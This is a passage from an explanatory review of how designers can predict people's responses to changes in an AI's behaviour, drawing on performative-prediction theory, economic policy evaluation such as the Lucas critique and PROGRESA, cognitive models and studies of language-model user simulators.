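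To find the optimum without trying every θ, Lin and Zrnic propose a method with three steps:

1. Deploy randomly chosen settings and record what happens.
2. Fit a model of how the outcomes depend on the setting.
3. Choose the setting with the lowest risk according to the fitted model.

Suppose the forecaster wrongly assumes that the probability of heads is linear in θ, with the form 0.5 + βθ. If θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting slope approaches μ + 0.75η, or 0.175, as the amount of data grows. The setting that minimises the risk under this model is (1 − β)/(2 − 4β), which is 0.825/1.3, or 0.635. Despite the wrong assumption, this setting is within 0.001 of the true optimum.

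The general result limits the *excess risk*, meaning how much worse the chosen setting is than the optimum:

excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all settings, between the true risk and the risk predicted by the model that would fit best with unlimited data. The statistical error is the largest gap, over all settings, between that model's prediction and the prediction of the model fitted to the data at hand. If E is the sum of the two errors, the fitted model's estimate of the risk is off by at most E at any setting. The chosen setting's true risk is therefore at most E above its estimate, and the true optimum's risk is at most E below its estimate. Since the chosen setting's estimated risk is no higher than the optimum's, its true risk is at most 2E higher than the optimum's.

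The bound describes the worst case and can be very loose. For the coin, the true risk and the straight-line model's risk differ most at θ = 1, by 0.025, so with unlimited data the bound allows an excess risk of 0.05. The actual excess risk is about 0.0000002, because the straight line is wrong mostly at values of θ that don't affect the choice.

### How fast the errors shrink

Under regularity conditions, the statistical error falls roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations. Lin and Zrnic compare this with a *bandit* method, which tries different settings and concentrates on the promising ones. It assumes no particular model of the response, only that similar settings produce similar data. They give its excess risk as roughly n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of adjustable parameters. With d = 5, halving the error takes 4 times as much data at the first rate and 64 (2⁶)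 times as much at the second.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), which introduced the bandit method, states the rate slightly differently, as n^(−1/(d+2)), where n counts deployments and d is a "zooming dimension" that reflects how many settings are close to optimal. If d is 5, halving the error takes 128 times as many deployments. But d can be much smaller than the number of settings, in which case the method needs far less data. The bound also shrinks when the data change little from one setting to another, because each deployment then gives more information about untried settings.

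The bandit method's error eventually goes to zero, while a misspecified model's usually does not. Suppose, ignoring constants, that the bandit method's excess risk is n^(−1/6) and the fitted model's is n^(−1/2) plus a permanent 0.05 from misspecification. The bandit method then needs about 63 million observations to match the fitted model. If the permanent part is 0.2, it needs about 12,000. Misspecification is the main source of the fitted model's error when the model is badly wrong about settings that affect the choice and there is enough data to nearly eliminate statistical error.

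In one of Lin and Zrnic's examples, most people behave as the model assumes and the rest behave arbitrarily. If the loss runs from 0 to 1 and 5% of people behave arbitrarily, their result implies that the permanent part is at most 0.2. In their simulations, the fitted model's excess risk fell quickly in every case. It approached zero when the model had the right form, and otherwise levelled off at a value that depended on how wrong the form was.

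The source of the data also matters, because a misspecified model fits best where it has most data. If the coin forecaster had only tried values of θ between 0 and 0.2, the fitted slope would have been 0.115 and the chosen setting 0.575. That setting is even further from the optimum than the one simple retraining reaches, and its excess risk is nearly 9,000 times what it was with data from the whole range. A mental-state model fitted to off-policy data can be inaccurate in the same way if its assumptions are wrong.

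This theory bears only partly on the choice between mental-state models and direct predictors, because it compares a fitted model of the response with a search that has no such model, and a direct predictor is also a fitted model. The bound of 2E applies to both mental-state models and direct predictors. A neural network should have a smaller misspecification error because it can take many more forms, but it has more parameters to estimate, so it will usually need more data. Lin and Zrnic suggest that neural networks could work well with enough data, but their proof of the n^(−1/2) rate relies on a convexity condition that neural networks generally don't meet. Their method also starts by deploying settings chosen at random from a wide range. The direct predictors that failed in the driving experiment never had data like that, and trying out policies at random may be the most difficult step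 for an AI that works with people.

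## Predicting responses to situations absent from the data

Designers who can't test a new AI policy on people have to predict the response using data from other situations. Governments have the same problem when they plan an untried tax or subsidy, and economists have long studied when such predictions fail and which assumptions can make them valid.

### When people learn that the policy has changed

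By the 1970s, economists were using large statistical models, fitted to past data, to forecast the effects of government policy. The models contained equations for how much households spend and firms invest. To simulate a new policy, economists changed the policy variables and kept the equations the same. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected that the equations summarise decisions people made while they expected the old policy to continue. When people expect a different policy, they decide differently and the equations no longer hold. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

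One of his examples concerns household spending. Suppose a household spends 90% of its "permanent income", a discounted average of what it expects to earn from now on. It estimates this from its income this year and in earlier years, giving each year half the weight of the year after it. With enough observations, an economist will find an equation that forecasts spending well from recent income, even without knowing why the equation works. Then the government announces a permanent supplement of $100 a year. The household raises its spending by $90 at once. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fitted equation forecasts a rise of only $47 in the first year, $69 in the second and $79 in the third, because it treats the guaranteed supplement like an ordinary good year that may not last. The forecast eventually catches up in this case, but the error may persist if the supplement grows every year.

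Errors of this kind can be large. An earlier study estimated how a tax credit for buying equipment affects investment, assuming that companies would regard the credit as permanent. But governments often offer such credits briefly, to persuade companies to invest sooner. Lucas considered a credit that lasts an average of one year, followed by an average of five years without one. If companies know this pattern, switching the credit on raises investment by about 4.5 times as much as the earlier method implies. The exact ratio depends on his assumption that companies adjust within a year.

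Lucas accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters kept them accurate by refitting them often and correcting for recent errors. But Lucas argued that this success was no evidence that the models could compare policies.

The same objection applies to a direct predictor of how people respond to an AI. Its parameters summarise the behaviour of people who expect the AI to act as it did in the records. Refitting the predictor weekly can keep it accurate about the current policy without making it better at comparing that policy with a new one. A mental-state model avoids the problem only if the beliefs it attributes to people change with the policy. The model in Sagheb and colleagues' driving study was fixed, so those beliefs could not change.

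Lucas's alternative was to estimate the parameters of people's behaviour, θ, as a function θ(λ) of the policy's parameters, λ. For a direct predictor, this means collecting records from many AI policies, each in use long enough for people to learn it. The hotel game did this on a small scale, with six bots.

Estimating the function also requires people to understand the policy. If a government changes its policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the new policy slowly and unevenly, and Lucas saw no way to forecast what they would do in the meantime. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". An AI's designers can do this by telling users how its behaviour has changed, at least if the new policy still works once people know about it.

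### Forecasting a subsidy that nobody has received

The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that many policy questions need much less than the full model of what people want and expect that Lucas's argument might seem to require. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls this idea *Marschak's maxim*. Researchers can often answer a particular question if they know some combination of the underlying parameters that the policy leaves unchanged, and this combination may be much easier to estimate than the separate parameters.

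Suppose people choose their working hours according to their wage and savings, and the government plans to top up wages by 20%. Someone who earns $10 an hour will then face the same choice as someone with equal savings who earns $12 today. A model that predicts hours directly from wages and savings, fitted before the subsidy exists, can therefore forecast the response to it without estimating how much people value their free time.

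*Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) tested this approach on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that pays poor families if their children attend school. School was already free, so its price did not vary in the records, but the amount a child could earn by working instead did. For example, a family might have a monthly income of 660 pesos and a son who could earn 550. The programme would pay the family 200 pesos a month for sending him to school. The table compares this family with one outside the programme that has a higher income and a child who could earn less.

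| Family | Money if the son attends school | Money if he works |
|---|---|---|
| Income 660, wage 550, payment 200 | 860 | 1,210 |
| Income 860, wage 350, no payment | 860 | 1,210 |

Both families have the same options, so they should be equally likely to choose school if the payment matters only as money and families with different incomes and wages don't also differ in how they value schooling. Todd and Wolpin could therefore forecast the payment's effect by comparing families that had never received it.

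The programme began as an experiment that randomly assigned 506 villages to take part or serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin made their forecasts from the control villages alone, then compared them with the effect the experiment measured. The figures are percentage-point increases in school enrolment.

| Children | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
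| All girls aged 12–15 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Boys aged 12–13 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| All boys aged 12–15 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The forecasts for girls were too low, but they correctly showed a larger effect at the older ages. For boys, the overall forecast was close only because the errors in the two age groups partly cancelled out. The forecasts are based on 400 girls and 429 boys, so chance may account for some of the error.

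The method also runs out of data quickly. For about a tenth of the children, the control villages contained too few families with the required combination of income and wage. When Todd and Wolpin considered a payment one and a half times as large, this was true for more than a third of girls and more than half of boys.

The equivalence also fails if the son could stay at home without working. If he did, a family in the programme would have 660 pesos, because PROGRESA pays nothing for a child who is out of school, while the comparison family would have 860. No combination of income and wage reproduces the choice the programme creates. To forecast what families would do, economists would have to assume a specific form for how families value money, schooling and a child's free time, which amounts to building a mental-state model.

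Designers can extend a direct predictor of responses to an AI in the same way. Suppose a navigation app plans to refund part of a driver's toll, which no app in the records has done. If drivers care only about the final amount they pay, a $2 toll with a $1 refund is equivalent to a $1 toll, and the records may contain plenty of those. The designers use the assumption about drivers' goals only to decide that the two situations are equivalent, and then fit the predictor as usual. The forecast will be wrong if drivers doubt that the refund will arrive. Many changes to an AI, such as an assistant starting to disagree with its users, also have no obvious equivalent in existing records.

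Any such forecast assumes that something stays the same when the policy changes. Todd and Wolpin (2023) call this structural invariance and describe it as critical for evaluating untried programmes. Rust warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that there may be no truly invariant parameters. For example, if using a coding assistant for a year makes a programmer care less about understanding the code, a reward function estimated at the start of the year will be out of date by the end.

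Models based on economic theory have also had an uneven record. Heckman recounts that many economists abandoned them in the 1980s, after finding that the estimates were sensitive to assumptions about functional form and sometimes absurd. A 1986 study seemed to show that the standard methods couldn't reproduce the results of an experiment on job training. But when Heckman and a colleague later discarded the models that didn't fit data from before the programme, the remaining ones closely matched the experiment. An AI's designers can run a similar check before they deploy a new policy, discarding models that can't reproduce how people respond to the current one, since those models are unlikely to predict responses to the new policy correctly.

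### New people and new choices

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared theory-based models with direct predictors on the same task. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers. Each participant had stated a *certainty equivalent* for lotteries with two possible prizes, which is the guaranteed sum they valued as much as the lottery.

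The researchers tested two economic models. In expected utility theory, a person values each prize and weights it by its probability. Cumulative prospect theory adds that people may distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The direct predictors were a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which averages the answers people gave for similar lotteries.

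When the researchers fitted and tested each method on the same group, the direct predictors were slightly more accurate for most groups. They then fitted the methods to one group and tested them on another. To make the scores comparable, they divided each method's error by the lowest error any method could achieve when fitted to the new group. A score of 1 therefore means that a method fitted to another group predicted as accurately as the best method fitted to the new one.

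The middle 90% of these scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest's worst failures were much worse. The same ranges also serve as forecasts for a group that nobody has studied, and each is guaranteed to contain the new group's score with a probability of at least 81%. This is lower than 90% because the new group may differ from all 44 old ones.

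The gap almost vanished when Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had considered the same lotteries. The direct predictors therefore handled new people about as well as the economic models did, but had trouble with new lotteries.

Suppose the records contain only lotteries with a 50% chance of winning a prize of up to $20, and people value each lottery at a quarter of its prize. A random forest forecasts by averaging recorded answers, so it can't forecast more than $5 for a 50% chance of $100. Expected utility theory can fit the same records by assuming that the utility of a prize is the square root of its dollar amount. The $100 lottery then has an expected utility of half the square root of 100, which is 5, the same as the utility of a guaranteed $25. People may answer differently for such a large prize, but $25 is at least a sensible guess.

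This suggests that people's responses are easier to predict when an AI behaves in familiar ways towards new users than when its behaviour is new. Designers who use a predictor to look for better actions will repeatedly face the harder case. In Swamy and colleagues' driving simulations, however, the mental-state model also had an advantage when the driver changed, though those drivers were programs.

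The 81% guarantee assumes that the new group is like a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues say that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to meet this condition. Their method could still work if designers had many past examples of policy changes, each with data from before and after. For example, a company that had stored its forecasts for dozens of earlier releases, and what users then did, could estimate how wrong its next forecast is likely to be. The study covers only isolated choices between sums of money, and neither of its direct predictors was a large neural network.

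### What past behaviour leaves open

Better theories can't always make up for missing data. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even a perfectly rational agent's past behaviour may not determine what it does in a new situation. Their agent has a *world model*, an internal account of what causes what, and always picks the action that this model says has the highest expected reward. The agent is also competent, meaning that its model is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it is observed. An observer with unlimited records of the agent's situations, actions and rewards tries to predict what it will choose after an intervention changes the environment.

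In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of them have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

The records show how the two types with healthy blood pressure respond: treatment 1 works for both of them and treatment 0 for only one. The other three types have never had healthy blood pressure, so the records don't show how they would respond if they did. Two world models can agree about everything in the records and disagree about those three types:

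| Situation | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, both world models | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will keep choosing treatment 1, while an AI with the second will switch to treatment 0. The observer can't tell which model the AI has.

The records do narrow the possibilities. The two types with healthy blood pressure make up 40% of patients, so treatment 1's success rate with the drug is 40% plus 0 to 60 points for the other three types. Treatment 0's success rate is 20% plus 0 to 60 points. Treatment 1's advantage in the AI's world model could be anywhere from −40 to +80 points. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

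Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all the remaining patients and treatment 0 works for all of them. Treatment 1 still leads by 90 − (45 + 10) = 35 percentage points, so the observer can be certain that the AI will not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues' theorem states exactly when an observer can use the records to rule out an action. The observer is more likely to be able to do this when the condition the intervention creates was already common.

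The theorem concerns competent AI agents that choose optimally. People misjudge the effects of their actions, don't always choose what they think is best, and seldom reveal how much they value the result. The negative part of the theorem still applies to them, because if the records can't determine what an ideal agent would do, allowing for mistakes only adds to the possibilities. The positive part doesn't, since a human doctor might choose treatment 0 even if we know that a perfect reasoner would refuse it.

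The observer could resolve the uncertainty with an experiment that gives the drug to a few patients and records what the AI chooses. The observer could instead assume more, as McFadden did in his BART forecast. He assumed that commuters would weigh a minute or a dollar spent on the new trains much as they did on existing transport. The records could not have proved this before the trains ran.

### Building theory into a flexible predictor

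In their review *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe how researchers have long alternated between widely applicable models and accurate ones. Rational-choice theory makes predictions for any situation, but people often violate it. Psychologists' lists of biases are more accurate in particular situations, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new one. Combined models start from a theory and use data to correct it.

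How much the theory helps depends on the amount of data. In a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, entrants could learn from results for 90 pairs. Models written by psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models did better than the psychological theories.

Peterson and colleagues, whose work Ho and Griffiths review, then used more than 10,000 pairs to compare neural networks with different amounts of theory built in. In prospect theory, the value of a gamble is

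Σ π(pᵢ) u(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a possible prize, pᵢ is its probability, u is the prize's subjective value and π is the weight a person gives to the probability. Psychologists usually pick formulas for u and π in advance. The researchers kept the overall form of the theory but let neural networks learn the functions from data.

Suppose people choose between a 50% chance of $40 and a guaranteed $15. At some point in the fitting, the networks assign the values u(40) = 6 and u(15) = 4 and the weight π(0.5) = 0.45. Winning nothing has a value of 0, and certainty has a weight of 1. The gamble is then worth 0.45 × 6, or 2.7, and the guaranteed sum is worth 4. With this difference, the noisily rational formula gives a forecast that 21% of people will gamble. If 40% actually gambled, the fitting procedure slightly raises u(40) and π(0.5) and lowers u(15). It then repeats this for other pairs of options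 until the forecasts stop improving.

The theory gives a 50% chance the same weight, π(0.5), in every gamble, whatever the prize. When the model adjusts that weight to fit one record, its forecasts also change for gambles it has not seen. A network without this structure has to learn from many separate examples that the weight is the same in each. However, if no recorded prize exceeds $50, the data don't constrain the learned value of $500, even with this structure.

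When trained on all the data, a network without any built-in theory predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory. A model that combined several classic theories did equally well and needed far less data to reach high accuracy. The training and test gambles were of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that the combined model would predict a different kind of decision better than the network. Ho and Griffiths expect generalisation to remain difficult for machine learning.

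Researchers can also introduce theory through the training data. In *pretraining*, they use a psychological theory to generate artificial choices in a wide range of situations, train a network to predict them, and then continue training it on human records. The network keeps roughly what it learned from the artificial choices except where human data are plentiful enough to correct it. Shapira and colleagues used the simulated players in their hotel game for a similar purpose, but mixed them with the human records instead of using them first.

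Another option is to keep the theory's formula and learn a correction to it. Suppose the noisily rational model forecasts that 73% of drivers will take route A, but 85% take it when the navigation app lists it first. A network can learn to add about 0.74 to the natural log of the odds for whichever route is listed first. If designers also penalise large corrections, the forecast will stay close to the theory where data are scarce.

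In another study that Ho and Griffiths review, Agrawal and colleagues used a flexible model to find out how to correct a simple one. They compared the two models' predictions, added features to the simple model where it predicted less well, and repeated this until it was about as accurate. Their data came from the Moral Machine project, which collected over 10 million judgements about whom an automated vehicle should hit in an unavoidable crash. People can understand how the resulting model makes its predictions, so designers can judge whether a correction should still apply after the AI changes. For instance, a preference for the first route on a list would presumably disappear if the AI switched to spoken directions.

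Laidlaw and Dragan's model from the cooking game also combines the approaches, since it starts from assumptions about how people pursue a goal and then adapts to each player.

All these methods rely on theory where human data are missing. In a situation unlike any in its data, a combined model is therefore about as reliable as its theory, unless the corrections it learned from other situations also apply.

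### One model for many experiments

Researchers can widen the range of situations in the training data instead of adding theory. Binz and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama, an open language model, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which cover more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, is a direct predictor that estimates a participant's next choice from the instructions and their choices so far.

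Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside the training data better than existing cognitive models did in almost every experiment. Binz and colleagues also tested it on a familiar task with a new cover story, a task with an extra option, and logical reasoning, a type of task absent from the training data. In all three, it predicted people's choices better than the language model it was built from. These changes are larger than a new set of gambles, but all three tests were still psychology experiments, and none involved people who had spent weeks getting used to an AI and then saw its behaviour change.

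Critics dispute what Centaur has learned. Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it can recall far longer strings of digits than any person, so good predictions on the training tasks don't mean that it shares human limits. Liu and Ding removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with an order to give a particular answer. People would have behaved differently after these changes, but on some of the tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices well. It may therefore have relied partly on patterns in the earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat a choice that had been rewarded.

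That would be a serious weakness in a predictor used to choose an AI's actions, because a proposed change in the AI's behaviour would appear mainly as a change in the predictor's input text. Designers can run a similar check on their own predictor. They can change the description of the AI's action, keep the history the same, and compare any change in the forecast with the difference in how people respond to the two actions.

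## Language models as simulated users

Centaur predicts which option someone will pick in an experiment. Chatbot users respond with messages, so a model that predicts their responses has to generate text. Developers build such models mainly as *user simulators*, which write the user's side of a conversation so that developers can train or test an assistant without real people.

A user simulator is a response map. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a distribution u(x | c, H, y), where c is the setting, H the conversation so far, y the assistant's reply and x the user's next message. The reply is the AI's action, and the possible responses are all the messages the user could send, as well as leaving the conversation. There are too many to list, so the simulator samples one at a time. To estimate how likely a user is to object to a reply, a developer can run the simulator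 100 times from the same point and count the objections.

Most simulators also receive an *intent*, a short description of what the user wants, which the assistant doesn't see. Developers training an assistant can choose the intents, but to forecast what a particular user will say, they would first have to infer that user's intent. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, measured how much the intent helps using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each word. On conversations from a collection their simulator had not trained on, the intent cut perplexity from 14.9 to 7.4. This may overstate the value of knowing someone's goal at the start, because a language model wrote each intent after reading the whole conversation. If the assistant's reply changed what the user wanted, the intent could already reflect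 that change.

### Role-playing and fine-tuning

The usual way to make a simulator is to tell an ordinary assistant model to play a user. A typical prompt states the user's goal and tells the model to stay in character, avoid giving too much detail and make occasional mistakes. Before each message, the model summarises the assistant's latest answer and writes down what the user is thinking. This method resembles a mental-state model, but it uses a stated goal instead of a reward function and written reasoning instead of a formula. It needs no records of users, but it assumes that a model trained to be helpful can predict how people behave and will act that way when asked.

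*Fine-tuning* continues a language model's training on records of real users. Naous and colleagues used 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. They trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict the person's messages instead of the assistant's, and marked the end of each conversation so that it would also learn when people leave. UserLM-8b is a direct predictor fitted by maximum likelihood. Its predictions depend on future users resembling the people in the logs and responding to similar replies in similar ways. Hidden confounders are a smaller concern than gaps in coverage, as with other logs of an AI's choices.

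GPT-4o was tested as an assistant helping simulated users with coding and maths problems. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but that is true only if UserLM-8b tells the assistant as much as a real user would. Later tests found that UserLM-8b often leaves out details.

Some newer simulators do include users' mental states. Phan and colleagues fine-tuned theirs partly on 2,155 conversations in which users reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) gives the simulator a hidden evaluation of the assistant, and reports more realistic behaviour than from role-playing models or fine-tuned ones without that evaluation.

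### Which simulator trains a better assistant

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged user simulators by the assistants trained with them. They built every simulator from the same 14-billion-parameter language model and, in the main comparison, started every assistant from the same 3-billion-parameter model. Each assistant talked with one simulator, in conversations of up to five turns. Two other language models, given the simulated user's intent, scored the assistant's helpfulness, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to raise that score.

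The simplest role-playing simulator generated the whole conversation. Another began with a real user's opening message, and a third added a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on 268,636 WildChat conversations and also began with real opening messages.

The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, creative piece or personal statement with help from two unnamed assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. Over at least five turns, participants chose the better reply each time, and the conversation continued from that reply. In the win rates below, a tie counts as half a win.

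| Assistants compared | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with simplest role-player vs starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with simplest role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Practising with the role-player made no difference that people could notice, while practising with the fine-tuned simulator led to a modest improvement. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because only the fine-tuned simulator had used real opening messages.

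A second test, WildBench, helps to separate the effect of real openings from that of fine-tuning. It uses language models to judge responses to 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat users. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player beat the starting assistant 55.4% of the time. Adding real openings raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas as well raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time. Real openings therefore account for some of the benefit, and fine-tuning adds more. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing and not statistically significant in maths or coding, where success depends less on handling the user well. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator, since its requests come from the same source as the simulator's training data.

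Suh and colleagues found that larger models helped fine-tuned simulators but not the persona role-player. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant's win rate over the starting assistant was 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. With the role-player, it was 61.3% originally, 60.0% with a newer language model of the same size, and 63.3% with a 32-billion-parameter model, differences small enough to be chance.

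The researchers suggest that larger fine-tuned models capture real users' behaviour better. The models' perplexity fell with size, from 4.85 to 4.22 and then 4.01, but most of the fall came between the two smaller models, whose assistants were about equally good. The fine-tuned simulator might also help simply by exposing the assistant to more varied behaviour, much as random choices seemed to make simulated players more useful in the hotel game.

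Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators that were not used to train it. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a row, because some simulators tend to produce higher scores than others.

| Simulator used in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with simplest role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
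| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest with every simulator, including those that were new to it. Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a cheap substitute for tests with people. The tests ranked the assistants correctly but measured the differences between them poorly. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 12 points above the starting assistant, yet people who wrote with both had no preference between them.

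### How closely simulators resemble customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders according to company policy. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions. In this study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks using the same instructions, and 31 language models then did the same. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

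Their index averages six scores out of 100. Four compare behaviour: style, how much information customers give, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to errors. The others compare how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it afterwards. For a behaviour that occurs at rate M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

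The simulators were mostly too cooperative. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only those, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it had unfortunately forgotten the order number. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

GPT-4o and the people also reacted differently when things went wrong. In one airline task, the agent kept finding reservations that didn't match the customer's trip. The person playing the customer repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and then told the agent to add three bags to one of the mismatched reservations. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its request or approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. People were more likely to accuse the agent of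 something.

This was hard to fix by prompting. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, the model became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The index describes average behaviour, but a response map requires more than that. The score for reactions to errors counts certain words and phrases in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. A simulator that complained as often as people do, but at random moments, could therefore score as well as one that complained when the agent was wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure a causal response to a particular failure.

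### Why the two studies seem to disagree

UserLM-8b, the fine-tuned simulator from Naous and colleagues, scored 62.0 on this index, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small role-playing model, scored 69.5. The fine-tuned simulator looked less human here, although in Suh and colleagues' study fine-tuned simulators trained better assistants than role-players from the same model family as Qwen2.5-7B did.

The two fine-tuned simulators were different models, but this probably explains little, because they scored similarly on the same test. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested both on 2,000 intents from WildChat in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They counted a simulated conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the intended details, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying out the intent, and was classified as human by at least one of three automatic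 detectors. UserLM-8b produced valid conversations 13.0% of the time, and Suh and colleagues' simulator did so 14.1% of the time.

The same test points to the task as the main reason. Gul and colleagues divided each intent into between one and seven pieces of information that the user had to convey:

| Simulator | Details conveyed, 1 piece | Details conveyed, 7 pieces | Valid, 1 piece | Valid, 7 pieces |
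|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 88% | 47% | 50% | 0% |
| Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator | 88% | 40% | 56% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, role-playing | 97% | 78% | 21% | 0% |

Role-playing models seldom sound human. Fine-tuned simulators sound more like people, but they lose track of detailed instructions and convey fewer of the details. These omissions do little harm when the simulated user wants help with a blog post, because a person asking for that can leave out a detail or change their mind. But if a simulated customer forgets which flight to change, the task becomes impossible. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores of specialised simulators to weak instruction-following, and Suh and colleagues expected theirs to struggle on τ-bench for the same reason. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that simulators trained on open-ended chat still sounded human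 in task-oriented conversations, but it did not test whether they completed the user's goal.

The comparison also depends on the measure. On reactions to errors alone, UserLM-8b scored 80.0, above GPT-4o's 72.4. Its scores were lower for style (30.8) and for how it gave information (50.8). An assistant might learn more from a user who objects to mistakes than from one whose messages are the right length, but the index gives these scores equal weight. The studies therefore don't contradict each other. Fine-tuning a simulator on chat logs helps an assistant learn to handle open-ended chat, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test a simulator fine-tuned on people's conversations with a customer-service agent.

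To get both qualities in one simulator, Gul and colleagues took a fine-tuned model and used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying the details and for writing messages that a detector classified as real. The detector was trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. They had to retrain it every 25 steps, because the simulator otherwise settled on a narrow style that the old detector classified as real. Conversations with the resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for real conversations. However, the naturalness standard was lenient. A separate detector, trained specifically on UserLM-2.0, gave the simulator's messages an average probability of 9.4% of being real, compared with 96.4% for messages from people.

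### Combining simulators

A simulator can sound human in every conversation and still represent only some kinds of people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

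| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Best single simulator | 0.246 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.411 (UserLM-8b) |
| Best pair | 0.226 (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) | 0.401 (UserLM-8b with either of those) |

UserLM-8b came closest on writing but ranked only seventh on coding, which again suggests that the value of fine-tuning depends on the task. Its training data overlapped with the test conversations, so its scores may be too favourable.

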